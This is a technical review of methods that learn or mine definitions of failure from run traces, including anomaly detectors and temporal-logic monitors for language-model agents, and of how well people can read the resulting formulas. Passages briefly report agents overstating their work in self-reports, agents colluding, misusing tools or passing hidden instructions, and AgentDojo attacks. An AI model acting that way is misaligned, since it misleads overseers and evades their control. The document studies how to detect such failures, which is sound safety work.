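Averaged across the faults, the combined detector found 76.8% of faulty runs and raised false alarms on 26.7% of normal ones. If one run in 100 were faulty, 1,000 runs would produce about 8 correct alarms and 264 false ones. Solomon and colleagues add a language model that reviews the alarms and removes about 60% of the false ones. The detectors also depended on labelled faulty runs, which they used to help choose each alarm threshold.

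*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) mines rules instead of training an autoencoder. Its test cases are an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. The program uses the tool calls in normal traces to infer which tools must come before others and which can occur in either order. If some patients go to orthopaedics before psychiatry and others go to psychiatry first, the program puts the two departments on the same level. It uses these levels to cut each trace into short units, such as "look up the symptom, analyse it, call orthopaedics". A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new trace raises an alarm if it contains an unknown unit or breaks a unit's conditions.

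For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones, so these faults are also artificial. With the mined rules, the language model DeepSeek-V3 reached an F1 score of 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 without them. The levels mattered most. Without them, the hospital score fell to 0.756. In a test at a technology company, the program caught 132 of 140 planted changes to an agent's sequence of steps. In one, the agent took only permitted steps but wrote its report before checking the code it was reporting on.

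*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model on about 32,000 labelled faulty runs and an equal number of normal ones. To make the faulty runs, the researchers took successful runs, changed one step in each, and had a language model continue from there as if nothing had happened. The changed step might contain an error, start a pointless detour or ignore a sign that the task was already finished. Because they knew which step they had changed, they had exact labels without marking the runs by hand.

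On held-out runs, the trained model scored 81.8% for telling faulty runs from normal ones (macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for both classes), compared with 70.4% for the same model without training. It identified the faulty step and its content in 53.8% of runs, while no untrained model reached 10%. When all tasks in simulated physical environments were left out of training and used for testing, the model still scored 83.1% for detection but found the faulty step in only 38.3% of runs. These test tasks had the same three kinds of planted fault as the training tasks.

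TraceAegis and TrajAD use traces of one agent at a time. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for groups of agents. It builds a graph with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as links, then uses a language model to check the nodes, links and paths for anomalies. For example, a node is anomalous if an agent uses a tool outside its role, and a link is anomalous if a message carries hidden instructions. A path can be anomalous even if each of its links is harmless. The checks are based on security policies and the context, not on a set of normal runs.

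He and colleagues demonstrate the method on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose group of agents. The cases include unauthorised tool use, manipulated prompts and collusion between agents. They leave tests on larger benchmarks to future work. Two case studies cannot show how many naturally occurring group failures the monitor would miss, or how often it would raise a false alarm.

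### Labels from a catalogue and definitions from a contract

MAST (Cemri et al., 2025) is a taxonomy for labelling natural failures in multi-agent runs. According to *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), it distinguishes 14 failure modes and draws on more than 1,600 traces, with a language model as judge to extend the labelling. The modes fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and poor checking or stopping. *CoAgent* (2026) cites an audit of over 200 multi-agent traces that attributed more than a third of all failures to misalignment between agents.

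Such labels could supply the faulty traces that formula learners need, but some modes would be much easier to learn than others. "Step repetition" leaves a visible pattern in the event log. "Information withholding" is harder because it means an agent failed to pass on something important, and an event log without the messages cannot show what the agent knew. Solomon and colleagues matched their detectors to MAST's modes and found that they covered the third group least, since recognising a missing check requires some idea of what a complete check is.

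The judge can also be wrong. In a different labelling task in S-Bus, a language model found that agents had overstated something in 32% of their reports about their own work, while human review put the rate at 49%. A formula learned from labels like these would reproduce the judge's mistakes. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) instead turns reported failure patterns into five classes, each with a condition that a program can check on the trace.

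Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, goes further and defines failures by a formal contract for how agents may share data. Suppose a travel agent program reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th. No component has malfunctioned, but the booking is wrong. Khan calls this stale generation and defines three related anomalies:

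- An agent acts on a list of tools that has since changed.
- An agent builds on another agent's work that is later withdrawn.
- The effects of tool calls, such as payments or emails, occur in the wrong order.

Khan wrote detectors for all four and proved with a program verifier that they flag exactly the histories that meet the definitions. The proof assumes that an agent's output depends only on what it has read, but language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Mined formulas have no such proof because there is no definition to check them against.

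Khan ran the detectors on 300 sessions with GPT-4o and found stale generation in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, depending on the task. The tasks with the lowest and highest rates were designed to produce those extremes, so the figures do not show how common the problem is in practice. Such faults also occur outside the laboratory. Khan reproduced a related one, in which one agent's update silently overwrites another's, from a bug report for deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. According to Khan, taxonomies like MAST largely omit such failures because the underlying benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared data. A detector trained on MAST's labels would therefore have few examples of them to learn from.

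### Supplied rules and missing records

Elkoussy and Perez also supply their rules instead of mining them. In their language, AgentLTL, a user can write

G(search → F cite),

which requires the agent to cite a source at some point after every search. Other rules can refer to data, for example by requiring every name in the final answer to appear in the output of some tool. Each rule i has a weight w_i, and the compliance score of a trace is

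C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

If three rules have weights 3, 2 and 1 and the agent violates the second, C = 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

Supplied rules can catch shortcuts that mined rules would accept. For example, an agent may answer a question about a program correctly from memory without opening the files. OAT labels runs by their outcome, so its training set would include that run as a success. If most successful runs took the shortcut, a mined rule might even require the shortcut. With supplied rules, AgentLTL flags the missing steps. In tests with seven language models, blocking a violating tool call once and warning the agent improved compliance for five of them. The supplied rules came from known correct solutions to artificial tasks, which an open-ended population of agents would not provide.

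How well even a well-chosen rule works depends on the trace. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules in a temporal logic that can refer to data. Each requires approval before a different kind of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. They checked the rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack.

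The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" could never hold, and the rules flagged every risky action, whether or not anyone had agreed to it. In the banking tasks, where payments are routine, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. A list of suspicious keywords would have done the same. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the logic can express, and they propose twelve fields that every trace should contain. The missing approvals are a bigger problem for a miner than for a person writing rules by hand, because a person can notice that they are missing, while a miner has no examples in the traces from which to learn that approvals matter.

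### Steering a search over many agents

All of these results concern detection, in which a program receives a run and determines whether or where it went wrong. Using the same formula or score to choose the next simulation is a different task. A search can find runs that score highly without being failures, as with the late burst of jobs in the queue, and a detector's accuracy on recorded runs does not show how often this would happen.

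Alsalehi and colleagues provide some evidence that a formula about a whole population can guide a search. They wrote a formula that required large spots and no small ones, using the pattern functions h_j their program had learned. An optimiser with 100 candidate solutions and at most 20 rounds then adjusted how fast the two chemicals spread. In about two and a half minutes, it found values that satisfied the formula with a robustness of 0.11. A falsifier could use the same method to look for a violation.

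The example is encouraging, but the problem was easy because the search had only two numbers to adjust and all 1,024 cells followed the same fixed equations. One of the values it found, 30, was also about three times the highest in the training runs, so the pattern functions were applied to pictures from conditions they had not been trained on. *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) studies a case closer to a population of separate agents. It uses STREL to guide the generation of traffic scenes, in which the links change as vehicles move, for example when a car blocks a motorcyclist's view of a pedestrian.

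Each run takes much longer with language-model agents. Alsalehi and colleagues' search needed up to 2,000 simulations. If a group of agents took five minutes per run, 2,000 consecutive runs would take about 167 hours. The agents also make random choices, so the same inputs may lead to a failure in one run but not the next. The search would therefore have to repeat promising runs or control the random choices as well as the inputs.

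Formulas that count agents can also leave a search without guidance. Like the robustness of a rule about gears, the robustness of n(φ) ≥ 2 changes only when an agent starts or stops satisfying φ. If 40 agents all become slightly slower but still finish in time, the count stays at 40 and the search gets no sign that it is approaching a failure. One remedy would be to add up the time each agent has to spare before its deadline. This sum still doesn't depend on how the agents are numbered, but 39 agents with ample time could hide one that is about to fail.

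## Whether people can read what was learned

Researchers who mine formulas often give readability as a reason to prefer them to anomaly scores. Raha et al. (2022), for example, argue that people can usually understand an LTL formula, so it can serve as an explanation. Many mining programs search for the smallest formula or penalise length, partly for this reason. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) limits the number of operators in its STL formulas to make them "more interpretable".

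How readable a formula is depends on what the reader wants to do with it. The smallest formula that separated the nominal queue traces from the runaway trace was F falls. Someone who only wants to understand why the runaway trace raised an alarm can quickly see from this formula that the backlog never fell.

Judging whether the formula `F falls` is a good definition of a healthy queue takes more work, because the reader has to imagine runs they haven't been shown. A run in which the queue dips briefly and then becomes overloaded satisfies `F falls`, and a reader who doesn't think of that run will approve the formula. To edit the formula, the reader then has to find a change that excludes this run and keeps the healthy ones, such as adding `G ¬(over ten)`.

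### Sorting near collisions into groups

The best evidence for readability comes from aviation. After stress tests of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, engineers need to know what kinds of near collision the tests have found. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that sorts the near collisions into groups and describes each group with temporal rules. The data came from 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, 863 of which ended in a near collision. Each was recorded once a second for 50 seconds, using 77 variables that included the aircraft's movements, the pilots' commands and the system's alerts.

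The grammar-based decision tree resembles the STL decision trees of Bombara and colleagues, but a node can hold any rule that a user-written grammar permits. For ACAS X, the grammar allowed "always", "eventually", comparisons, differences and counts. It also matched each physical quantity with suitable constants, so the program compared headings with angles and not with climb rates.

At each node, the program searches for the rule e with the lowest value of

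f(e) = w₁ I_G + w₂ N_e.

I_G, the Gini impurity, measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. If a fraction p of a group's encounters are near collisions, the group contributes 2p(1 − p), which is zero for a pure group. N_e is the number of nodes in the tree that shows how the grammar builds the rule, so longer rules get a larger penalty. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much purity the program can give up for a shorter rule.

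In the queue example, the rule F falls separates A, B and C from the runaway trace, so I_G is 0. A rule that all four traces satisfy does not separate them, so I_G is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. G ¬(over ten) also has an I_G of 0, but F falls has a smaller length penalty.

Lee and colleagues tried three ways of searching for rules. Genetic programming, which exchanges and randomly changes parts of candidate rules, worked best. The table gives averages over 20 random divisions of the data, with 30% held out for testing:

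| Method | Accuracy | F1, averaged over both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar-based decision tree | 95.9% | 0.878 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 93.8% | 0.804 |
| Random forest | 92.5% | 0.613 |
| Naive Bayes | 87.1% | 0.713 |

F1 is more useful than accuracy here, since a program that always answered "no near collision" would be 91.4% accurate. The other methods were at a disadvantage because they received every variable at every second as a separate input, 3,850 in all, and could not express "at some point". The comparison included no other method that learns temporal formulas.

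The rules averaged 5.38 symbols, but the description of a group joins all the rules on the path to it from the top of the tree. The tree that Lee and colleagues discuss had four levels of rules and 16 groups, so a description made of average-length rules would contain about 22 symbols. To help readers, they suggest attaching an English phrase to each part of the grammar, which turns a rule into a sentence such as "at some point, advisory is active and pilot is responding".

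Six of the 16 groups consisted of near collisions. In one of these, the aircraft cross in altitude early and seem to be moving apart, so ACAS X delays its alert to avoid disturbing the pilots unnecessarily. The aircraft then turn back towards each other. By the time one of the pilots begins to follow the late alert, less than five seconds remain. Stress testing had also found the patterns in two other groups: a sudden climb or dive at the last moment, and a crossing during the pilot's response delay.

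Lee and colleagues report that the results informed the development of ACAS X, so the rules were useful to experts trying to understand failures. But rule length was the study's only measure of readability. The researchers who explained the groups knew the system and could look at plots of the encounters as well as the rules.

### Asking people to judge formulas

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. Three of the papers cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone besides their own authors.

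They then ran a test with 62 adults, including some from formal-methods research groups. Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification that limited the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home while avoiding the stationary red players. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, meaning every plan that satisfied it would win, that it allowed a losing plan, or that no plan could satisfy it. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and earned money for correct answers.

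They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve too many specifications. They were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone who reviewed a mined definition of failure in this way would accept formulas that miss some failures.

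Experience with formal methods helped only a little (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. Formula length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, had no significant effect either, although there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on complex formulas.

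People do better when they only have to check one trace. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues gave students and researchers who already knew LTL a formula and a trace and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found significantly more right than wrong ones in every comparison except one, which concerned traces that violated the formula. These participants had more training than most of Siu's and only two answers to choose from, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Greenman's participants were fairly good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes translating English into formulas, which suggests that editing a formula is harder than reading it.

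Some misreadings of temporal logic are common enough to have names. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor whose 254 users answered 2,261 questions, 23.4% of them wrongly. The most common mistake, behind 29% of the wrong answers, was reading in an "always" that wasn't there. For example, some users read G(x → y), which means "whenever x holds, y holds at that moment", as if y had to hold from then on.

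Another 24% of the wrong answers came from other ways of reading a formula as stronger than it is. Such mistakes matter for mined formulas because a reader who takes `F falls` to mean that the backlog falls and keeps falling would think the formula rules out the overload after a dip.

### Training, pictures and plain language

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up experiment that tried to improve people's judgement by having them work with examples. Some of the 55 participants only judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Others first had to draw example runs on the grid, either three winning runs before answering "valid" or one losing run before answering "invalid". For some of those who drew runs, a program checked whether each run satisfied the specification.

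| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No example runs | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Example runs without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Example runs with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The exercise took much longer, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from random guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider such accuracy unacceptable for most real systems. The figures exclude eight people who gave up. Without feedback, 34% of the example runs violated the specification. Even correct examples could mislead people. Some drew three winning runs that the specification permitted, then approved it even though it also permitted a losing run.

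One participant worked much like a falsifier, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program generate varied runs that only just satisfy the specification and show them to the reviewer.

Roy and Huang don't ask the user to judge formulas at all, because they think non-experts can't be expected to. The user judges single traces instead, which is easier. In one of their examples, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The program is choosing between two formulas, one of which requires only that a delivery follows each pickup. It shows the user a trace with two pickups and then one delivery. The user rejects the trace, which rules out that formula. The simulated user in this example labelled 16 traces in total.

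Other work tries to make the formula itself clearer. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses a program that draws formulas as timelines. It also uses language models to explain which part of a written requirement corresponds to which part of the formula.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) uses a language model to translate a requirement into STL, then puts the formula back into English for the user to accept or correct. In one case, a projector blind had to remain closed for five minutes, but the model used "eventually" instead of "always". The English version said that the blind would be closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds", which made the error obvious. After a correction in ordinary words, the model produced the right formula. This method also lets people who cannot write temporal logic edit it.

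On 500 requirements, with a language model simulating the user, such corrections raised the accuracy of the strongest translators from about 89% to 99%. Experts checked 634 formulas accepted by the automated procedure and found 629 correct. Of 280 sessions with real users, 202 ended with the user accepting a formula. Ye and Yin don't report how many of those formulas were correct, which matters if people tend to approve formulas too readily.

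These results don't contradict Siu's finding that English text failed to help, because the tasks differ. Ye and Yin's users compare a sentence with a requirement they already have in mind, while Siu's participants had to work out everything a specification allowed. Reviewing a mined formula is more like the second task. "The backlog falls at some point" is clear English, but the reader still has to realize that it is also true when the backlog dips and an overload follows.

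### How far the grid game carries over

Siu and colleagues caution against applying their percentages to real engineering. Engineers might do better than the participants, who were new to the task, because engineers know their own systems, can run more simulations and have more to lose from a mistake. They might also do better because mined formulas can be much shorter than those tested, which had up to 49 symbols in the first experiment and 97 in the second.

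In other ways, engineers have a harder task. Participants knew from the rules of the game exactly what counted as success, while engineers often mine a formula because nobody has written down what counts as success. Participants also only had to consider whether a specification allowed a bad run. Someone reviewing a mined formula must also check whether it forbids harmless runs, as F(q ≥ 6) forbids the quiet day.

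In both settings, the main question is whether every run that satisfies the formula is acceptable. The experiments don't measure how often engineers get this wrong, but they show that a person can understand each symbol and still answer incorrectly. Until someone tests engineers on formulas mined from their own systems, a reviewer's approval should count as weak evidence. Testing the formula on new traces, including known failures, is a better check.

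### What a detector's score explains

An anomaly score doesn't give a reviewer a rule to inspect, but it can help them find where to look. OAT, for instance, scores each step of a language-model agent's run. A person can start with the highest-scoring steps instead of reading hundreds, but the scores don't identify what is wrong with a step.

Feature attribution divides a score among the measurements that went into it. This is easy for a reconstruction error, which is a sum over the readings. The small autoencoder for the queue rebuilds the runaway trace as about 2.1 times the average nominal day:

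| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual backlog | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Rebuilt backlog | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.6 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Share of the error | 0.8% | 4.1% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 20.0% | 63.6% |

The last two readings account for 84% of the error, which correctly points the reviewer to the end of the run. The other shares are less helpful. The backlog first exceeds ten at time 3, but that reading contributes almost nothing because the autoencoder predicts 12.5 jobs there. At time 2, the error comes from a backlog that is lower than predicted, although the run's problem is overload. On the frozen trace, the first reading has the largest share of the error, 43%, although the fault is that the backlog never changes.

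More elaborate attribution methods also explain only why the detector gave a high score, which may have little to do with why the queue stalled. For someone investigating one failed run, a plot with the unusual part highlighted may still be as useful as a formula.

Scores are less helpful for the other two uses. An engineer has to run a detector on many traces to judge it, because there is no short statement of what it accepts. The engineer also cannot edit it directly. Making it accept the quiet day, for example, would mean changing the training data, the measurements or the threshold.

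### Combining a readable pattern with a learned score

*Formal Specifications with Data-Driven Signal Analysis* (Bloem, Maderbacher and colleagues, 2026) combines formulas and scores in a method named SIGMA. The test case is a voltage regulator, a circuit that holds its output close to a set voltage when the supply or the load changes. After such a change, the output jumps and then settles. Small oscillations may continue within the specified limits and still make the circuit less reliable over time. Experts can recognise the harmful ones by eye but find them hard to define.

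SIGMA lets the engineer specify where to look and what to measure, and learns only what normal measurements look like:

1. A timed regular expression, which is a pattern of events with limits on their duration, finds the part of the signal that follows each disturbance.
2. The program fits three connected straight lines to this part and keeps the stretch covered by the third, where the output should have settled.
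3. Signal processing reduces the stretch to a few named measurements, such as its slope and its average frequency weighted by strength.
4. A one-class model turns the measurements into an anomaly score.

The engineer can then combine the scores of all the stretches in a trace, for example by taking the highest.

Bloem and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) on a simplified behavioural model of a 5-volt regulator. Each used four measurements. In the training runs, they changed one parameter of the circuit or its inputs at a time. They then tested both detectors, without retraining, on runs with several changes at once, on regulators for other voltages, and on a detailed simulation of a 3.3-volt regulator down to its transistors. The detailed simulation takes about ten hours per run, so a detector trained on the cheap model would be valuable if it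 worked there. The counts in the table follow from the reported accuracies and F1 scores:

| Test | Faults found, autoencoder | Faults found, SVM | False alarms, autoencoder | False alarms, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V, one change | 102 of 127 | 109 of 127 | 5 of 103 | 5 of 103 |
| 5 V, several changes | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| 3.3 V | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
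| 1.5 V | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 23 of 27 | 22 of 27 |
| 3.3 V, transistor level | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 30 of 58 | 53 of 58 |

Both detectors worked well on the kind of runs they had learned from. On the transistor-level model, the autoencoder missed five of the six faults, and the SVM found all six only because it flagged nearly everything. Bloem and colleagues attribute this to a shift in normal measurements and suggest resetting the threshold with a few normal runs from the transistor-level model.

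They also compared SIGMA with a purely symbolic rule that set limits on three simple measurements over the last 30% of each interval. The rule found only 14 of 48 faults in the behavioural model. This doesn't show how much of SIGMA's advantage comes from learning, because the rule also used cruder measurements and a cruder choice of interval, and was tested on different intervals.

SIGMA's alarms are easier for a reviewer to interpret than those of a detector that takes in the whole signal, because each alarm refers to a specific stretch of the signal after a specific disturbance and to a few quantities that an engineer can plot. The engineer can also edit the pattern or the list of measurements by hand. However, the boundary between normal and faulty combinations of measurements is still hidden inside the learned model. The study tested how well SIGMA detects faults but did not test whether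 engineers understood its alarms.

The readable part also fails if the output hasn't settled by the end of the run or the third line starts too early, because the program then has no valid stretch to measure. An expert removed such cases before training and testing, so the results don't cover them. A regulator that never settles would therefore need a separate rule, such as the settling-time template that exposed the fault in the diesel engine.

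## The risk of describing only past failures

SIGMA produces no measurement for a voltage regulator that never settles, because the engineers who chose its pattern expected the output to settle. Every learned definition of failure depends on similar expectations, which come from the faulty traces people have collected, the signals and templates they have chosen, the range of traces they have accepted as nominal, and the behaviour the simulator can produce.

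### How the past enters a learned definition

If the only faulty trace is an overload, a program learns what distinguishes overloads from normal days. In the queue example, suppose the program has the nominal traces A, B and C and the faulty runaway trace, and fits an upper limit π on the backlog. The table gives the limits that separate the runaway trace from the nominal ones, and the robustness of the frozen trace (the deadlock) under those limits.

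| Rule | Limits that separate the traces | Robustness of the frozen trace |
|---|---|---|
| The backlog never exceeds π | 8 to just under 18 | at least +5 |
| The backlog never exceeds π from time 3 on | 7 to just under 18 | at least +4 |
| The backlog is at most π at some time from 3 on | 3 to just under 12 | at least 0 |
| The last reading is at most π | 3 to just under 18 | at least 0 |

The deadlock satisfies all four rules for every value of π, because any limit high enough to allow the nominal traces also allows a backlog stuck at 3. The formula F falls catches it, but many other formulas separate the same traces, and the labels give no reason to choose one that also catches deadlocks.

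The choice of signals can hide a failure completely. A deadlock and a steadily working queue can leave the same record of the backlog, so no formula or score computed from the backlog can flag one and accept the other, however many traces are collected. Templates have a similar effect, since a program that only fits upper limits cannot produce a rule that a backlog should rise or fall.

This effect can be large, as recorded data from ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN, show. In *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, Wang (2026) added eight types of artificial defect to real collision data and tried to detect them in histograms that each covered about a minute. One defect imitated a switched-off module in a part of ATLAS that measures energy, and the anomaly detectors caught at most 1% of these cases. Even a test given the defect's exact pattern and applied to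 the most affected histogram would have caught only 14% of the strongest cases. The public data don't include the signals closer to the hardware, which might have shown the fault.

The right signals are hard to choose in advance. Emmott and colleagues point out that someone who knew which features describe the anomalies would not need an anomaly detector, because a simple rule or an ordinary classifier would work.

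A failure can also resemble a nominal trace. If engineers have labeled a steady day with a constant backlog of 3 as nominal, a detector will classify a later deadlock as nominal too. Sometimes normal runs vary so widely that failures fall within their range. Wang trained an autoencoder, a principal-component method and an isolation forest on clean data from earlier runs of ATLAS. With false alarms on 1% of clean blocks, the three detectors found only 1% to 3% of the defects because normal runs differed so much. Comparing each block with the rest of its own run raised the detection rate to about 25%.

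The narrower comparison, which checks each minute against the rest of the same run, cannot detect a fault that lasts for the whole run. For example, in one run that ATLAS had certified as good, all 2.35 million events that Wang read carried an error flag from a calorimeter.

Too few nominal traces cause false alarms. DICE's search for rule exceptions and Output Space Exploration's search for varied outputs can supply more of these traces, but only if the simulator can produce them.

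Some failures are missing from the traces because the simulator cannot produce them. If simulated agents always stop waiting after a time limit, they will never deadlock, though real agents without that limit might. Roy and Huang describe a simulated taxi that can only deliver a passenger it has picked up. "The taxi eventually delivers" and "the taxi eventually picks up and then delivers" therefore hold in exactly the same runs, so no simulation can show which one the user meant. If a real system recorded deliveries without a pickup, only the longer formula would detect the fault.

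### Whether learning from nominal traces avoids the problem

A program trained only on nominal traces has never seen a failure, so faulty traces cannot bias it towards old ones. For example, the tight rule F(q ≥ 6), fitted only to A, B and C, flags the deadlock even though nobody has recorded a deadlock before.

But someone had to choose a template with a lower limit. With an upper limit, the same three nominal traces give G(q ≤ 8), which the deadlock satisfies, so the program misses the failure even though it used no faulty traces. The range of nominal traces and the limits of the simulator also matter as much as before. Wang's three weakest detectors were trained only on clean data.

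Using known failures to help set alarm thresholds, as LumiMAS does, can still make a detector favour the kinds of failure already recorded.

### What old failures are good for

Old failures do come back, and a rule mined from one takes little effort to use as a regression test, which checks whether a new version has reintroduced an old fault. The inferred satellite limit in gpsd, for example, kept exposing related bugs after the first one. A rule used this way doesn't have to describe other kinds of failure.

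A few recorded failures can also make a detector much better. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple recurrent network on labelled data. Five to seven failure events were enough for the network to score higher on a measure of prediction certainty than more complex detectors trained without labels.

With 12 events from one benchmark, the network averaged 39.9 across six measures, below both a deep detector without labels (45.2) and principal component analysis (44.2). With 35 events, it averaged 47.9, above both the deep detector (43.4) and principal component analysis (46.3). The test events came later than the training events, but Zhong and colleagues did not hold out any kind of failure, so the network may mostly have recognised kinds it had seen in training.

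*ADBench* (2022), a comparison of many detectors, suggests that labels are most useful when anomalies resemble one another, because a few examples can then represent the rest. Methods that used labels beat the best method without them on these clustered anomalies, but most did worse than that method on three other kinds of anomaly.

A mined rule may not even detect the failures it was meant for. Dória and Campos (2026), in *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, mined IF-THEN rules for five kinds of Linux failure. When they audited the rules, those for processor failures, kernel failures and hangs detected none, and they found no stable rule for crashes. The rules for memory failures had a recall of 67% and a precision of 26%. Before using a mined rule as a regression test, a tester should check that it detects recurrences of the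 old failure in traces it was not fitted to.

### Whether labelled failures help to find new kinds

Training on labelled failures can make a detector worse at finding other kinds of failure. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared networks trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one class of labelled anomaly. They tested both on each of the other classes at the same false-alarm rate and measured the change in recall.

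One dataset contained normal radio signals and several kinds of misuse. Without labels, the network detected almost none of one kind. With labels for that kind, its recall rose to over 93% for both that kind and a similar one, but fell by more than 50% for two dissimilar kinds. When Ye and colleagues labelled one of those dissimilar kinds instead, recall on the others hardly changed.

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures of clothes, with tops as the normal class. Labelled shirts, which look much like tops, improved the detection of pullovers but reduced it for some dissimilar classes. Labelled sneakers raised recall to 80% or more for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and left the other classes roughly unchanged. They suggest that anomalies close to normal data change the scoring function most, and so affect the detection of other anomalies unevenly.

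This matters for mined specifications because the failures engineers most want to label are often the subtle ones that existing checks miss. If the same pattern holds for simulation traces, labeling those failures could make the detector worse at finding quite different ones.

More varied labels seem to reduce the danger. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) reports that an ordinary classifier trained on few labels was vulnerable to new kinds of anomaly, and that detection improved as the labelled anomalies became more diverse. *AnoOnly* (2023) found that giving labelled anomalies more weight in training improved detection of both seen and unseen types of image, although the unseen types remained harder to detect. However, when Ye and colleagues labelled both shirts and sneakers, most classes of clothing benefited but recall for trousers fell.

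*IMPACT* (2026) compares training time-series anomaly detectors on ten labelled examples of every anomaly class with training them on ten examples of a single class. Its own detector did best in both settings, but on recordings of epileptic seizures, the detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks an anomaly above a normal example, fell from 82.9% to 75.7% with labels for only one class. Part of the drop may be due to having fewer labels in total.

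The ATLAS study has the clearest recent figures. Wang trained a classifier on the artificial defects, then retrained it, leaving out one defect type at a time. For a third version, Wang added generic synthetic failures to the training data, such as a random region with missing particles. All three versions had a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

| Defects | Type in training | Type left out | Type left out, generic failures added |
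|---|---|---|---|
| All types and strengths | 43% | 18% | 34% |
| Dead calorimeter region, strongest cases | 80% | 4% | 58% |
| Muon sector off, strongest cases | 95% | 0% | 75% |
| Hot spot, strongest cases | 100% | 54% | 99–100% |

A scan for simple patterns such as bumps and gaps found 25% of all the defects without training on any of them. The classifier was therefore much better than the scan on familiar defects but worse on unfamiliar ones.

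The classifier even scored some very large deviations as harmless. According to Wang, this happened because, with a defect type left out, the only deviations that large in the training data were harmless oddities from real runs. The classifier relies on decision trees, which do not extrapolate beyond their training data.

Adding the generic failures almost doubled recall for the types left out of training and lowered it by three percentage points for the known types. But Wang cautions that the generic failures share broad mechanisms with the artificial defects. The left-out types introduced new patterns but no new mechanisms.

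### Holding out a whole type of failure

A random split into training and test traces cannot reveal this weakness, because both parts contain the same types of failure. A better test leaves out a whole type:

1. Group the known failures by cause. For the queue, the groups might be overloads, deadlocks and lost jobs.
2. Remove one group, such as the deadlocks, from everything that shapes the result, including the training traces, the choice of signals and templates, and the tuning of thresholds.
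3. Learn the formula or score from the remaining traces. For a score, set the threshold on nominal traces at a fixed false-alarm rate.
4. Apply the result to recorded deadlocks and count how many it flags.
5. Use it to steer a search in a simulator that can deadlock. Count the deadlocks with a separate, hand-written check, and compare the result with a random search of the same length.
6. Put the deadlocks back, remove the next group and repeat.

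The search in step 5 is necessary because a score that flags recorded deadlocks may still lead the search towards something else, such as a late burst of jobs.

The tester should report recall for each type of failure. If the test set contains 95 overloads and 5 deadlocks, a detector that finds every overload and no deadlocks has an overall recall of 95%. A tester who compares detectors by overall recall may also choose the wrong one. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) compared models under different sensor failures and found that some that performed best under one kind of failure were among the worst affected by another. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found that recall varied substantially across nine types of silent tool failure in language-model agents.

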